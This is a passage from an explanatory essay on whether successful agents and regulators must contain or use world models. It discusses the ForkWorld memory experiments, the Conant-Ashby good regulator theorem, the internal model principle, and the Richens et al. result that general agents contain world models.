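Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has to take either the upper or the lower arm. In one version, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, worse than the 50% it could get by always taking the same arm, apparently because the contradictory training kept it from settling on either. An agent that could see its last few steps and actions succeeded 88% of the time, and two with a learned memory succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. On the first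 visit to the fork, the researchers couldn't tell from any agent's internal state which version it was in. On later visits, a simple probe identified the version with 97–100% accuracy for the agents with memory, but only at chance level for the agent without it.

These agents need memory, but not necessarily prediction. A simple rule about the past solves the task: "If 'up' took me down, use the other control." A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows that an observer can decode how the environment works from the agent's memory. But it assumes that the memory is good enough to estimate the values of certain test goals, and those values are averages over possible next states. The theorem therefore assumes much of the predictive knowledge it recovers.

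### Good regulators and internal models

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem about it in 1970, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. As stated in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), it covers only the simplest regulators among those that keep the outcome as predictable as possible.

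Suppose a regulator has to keep a room at 20 degrees on cold, mild and hot days by heating it, doing nothing or cooling it. The simplest perfect regulator has one response for each kind of day, and Conant and Ashby count this mapping from days to responses as a model. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two equally good heaters would work just as well, but their theorem excludes it as needlessly complex. Richens and colleagues add that the mapping could even give the same response to every state. The mapping also doesn't predict anything, because it gives a response to today's weather without any information about tomorrow's or about what the heater will do.

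The *internal model principle* of control theory, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is more specific. Suppose a draught cools a room at a constant rate. A heater whose power is proportional to the error, meaning how far the room is below its target temperature, will always leave the room slightly too cold, because at the target the heater would be off. A controller that adds up the error over time can remove it completely. Once the error reaches zero, the sum stops changing and keeps the heater at exactly the power needed to offset the draught.

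The stored sum follows the same law as the draught, which is to stay constant. In general, a linear controller can cancel a disturbance completely, and still do so after small changes in the system it controls, only if it contains a copy of the law that generates the disturbance. For a disturbance that rises and falls like a wave, it needs an oscillator of the same frequency. Unlike Theorem 1, this result is about a controller's parts. But the required part models the disturbance rather than the effects of the controller's own actions, so it doesn't give the controller lookahead.

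Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, tried to prove that something close to Conant and Ashby's original claim holds for every regulator. They show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees or below and off at 21 or above. If the room starts between 19 and 22, it stays in that range. An observer can say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heating is on, and at 21 or 22 whenever it is off. These beliefs are always true, and they change correctly as new readings arrive.

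The same theorem applies to a doorstop, which has only one state and so a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such a model trivial. In their view, the model belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the regulator. This makes their theorem very general, but it can't distinguish agents that predict from agents that don't, because under it every regulator that works has a model.

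### Encoding a model and using it

Theorem 1 can distinguish between agents, at least by how much information they hold. The gate table covered a single goal. Suppose an engineer adds either-or goals to it. One of these is to either wait now and later get through the gate by walking toward it while it is open, or step left now and later fail to get through that way. The correct entry is "left", because an open gate always shuts as the agent moves. Anyone could work out the gate's behaviour from that entry. A table that covered every such goal would hold all the information in a predictive model, although the agent would still only look up a row and column.

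A general agent therefore can't do without a model, if that means doing without the information, though narrow agents such as Herbert still can. There is also a practical reason to doubt that a general agent would be a table. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. A table of only the first moves for 50 values of k would need 100,000 entries to cover them all, so storing the probabilities and calculating each bet would take far less memory. But this argument is about storage, which is not part of the theorem.

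Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The conference version of their paper (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) was titled *General agents need world models*. The revised title replaces "need" with "contain", which describes the result better as long as readers don't take it to mean that a separate part of the agent holds the information.

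In practice, too, a system can have a world model without using it to plan. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives video generators as examples of world models without planners. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) examines agents that can call on a simulator but, as its title indicates, have trouble using it. The survey *World Models* (2026) covers methods that look ahead during training and methods that look ahead when the agent has to act. Agents of either kind could satisfy Theorem 1.

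Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that a general agent must learn how its world works. But the theorem doesn't restrict training methods, so model-free training may well produce a general agent that has a model, as it produced a model in the Sokoban network.

Questioning a general agent can therefore show what it has learned, but finding out whether it uses a forecast when choosing an action still requires a test like the one Bush and colleagues ran.
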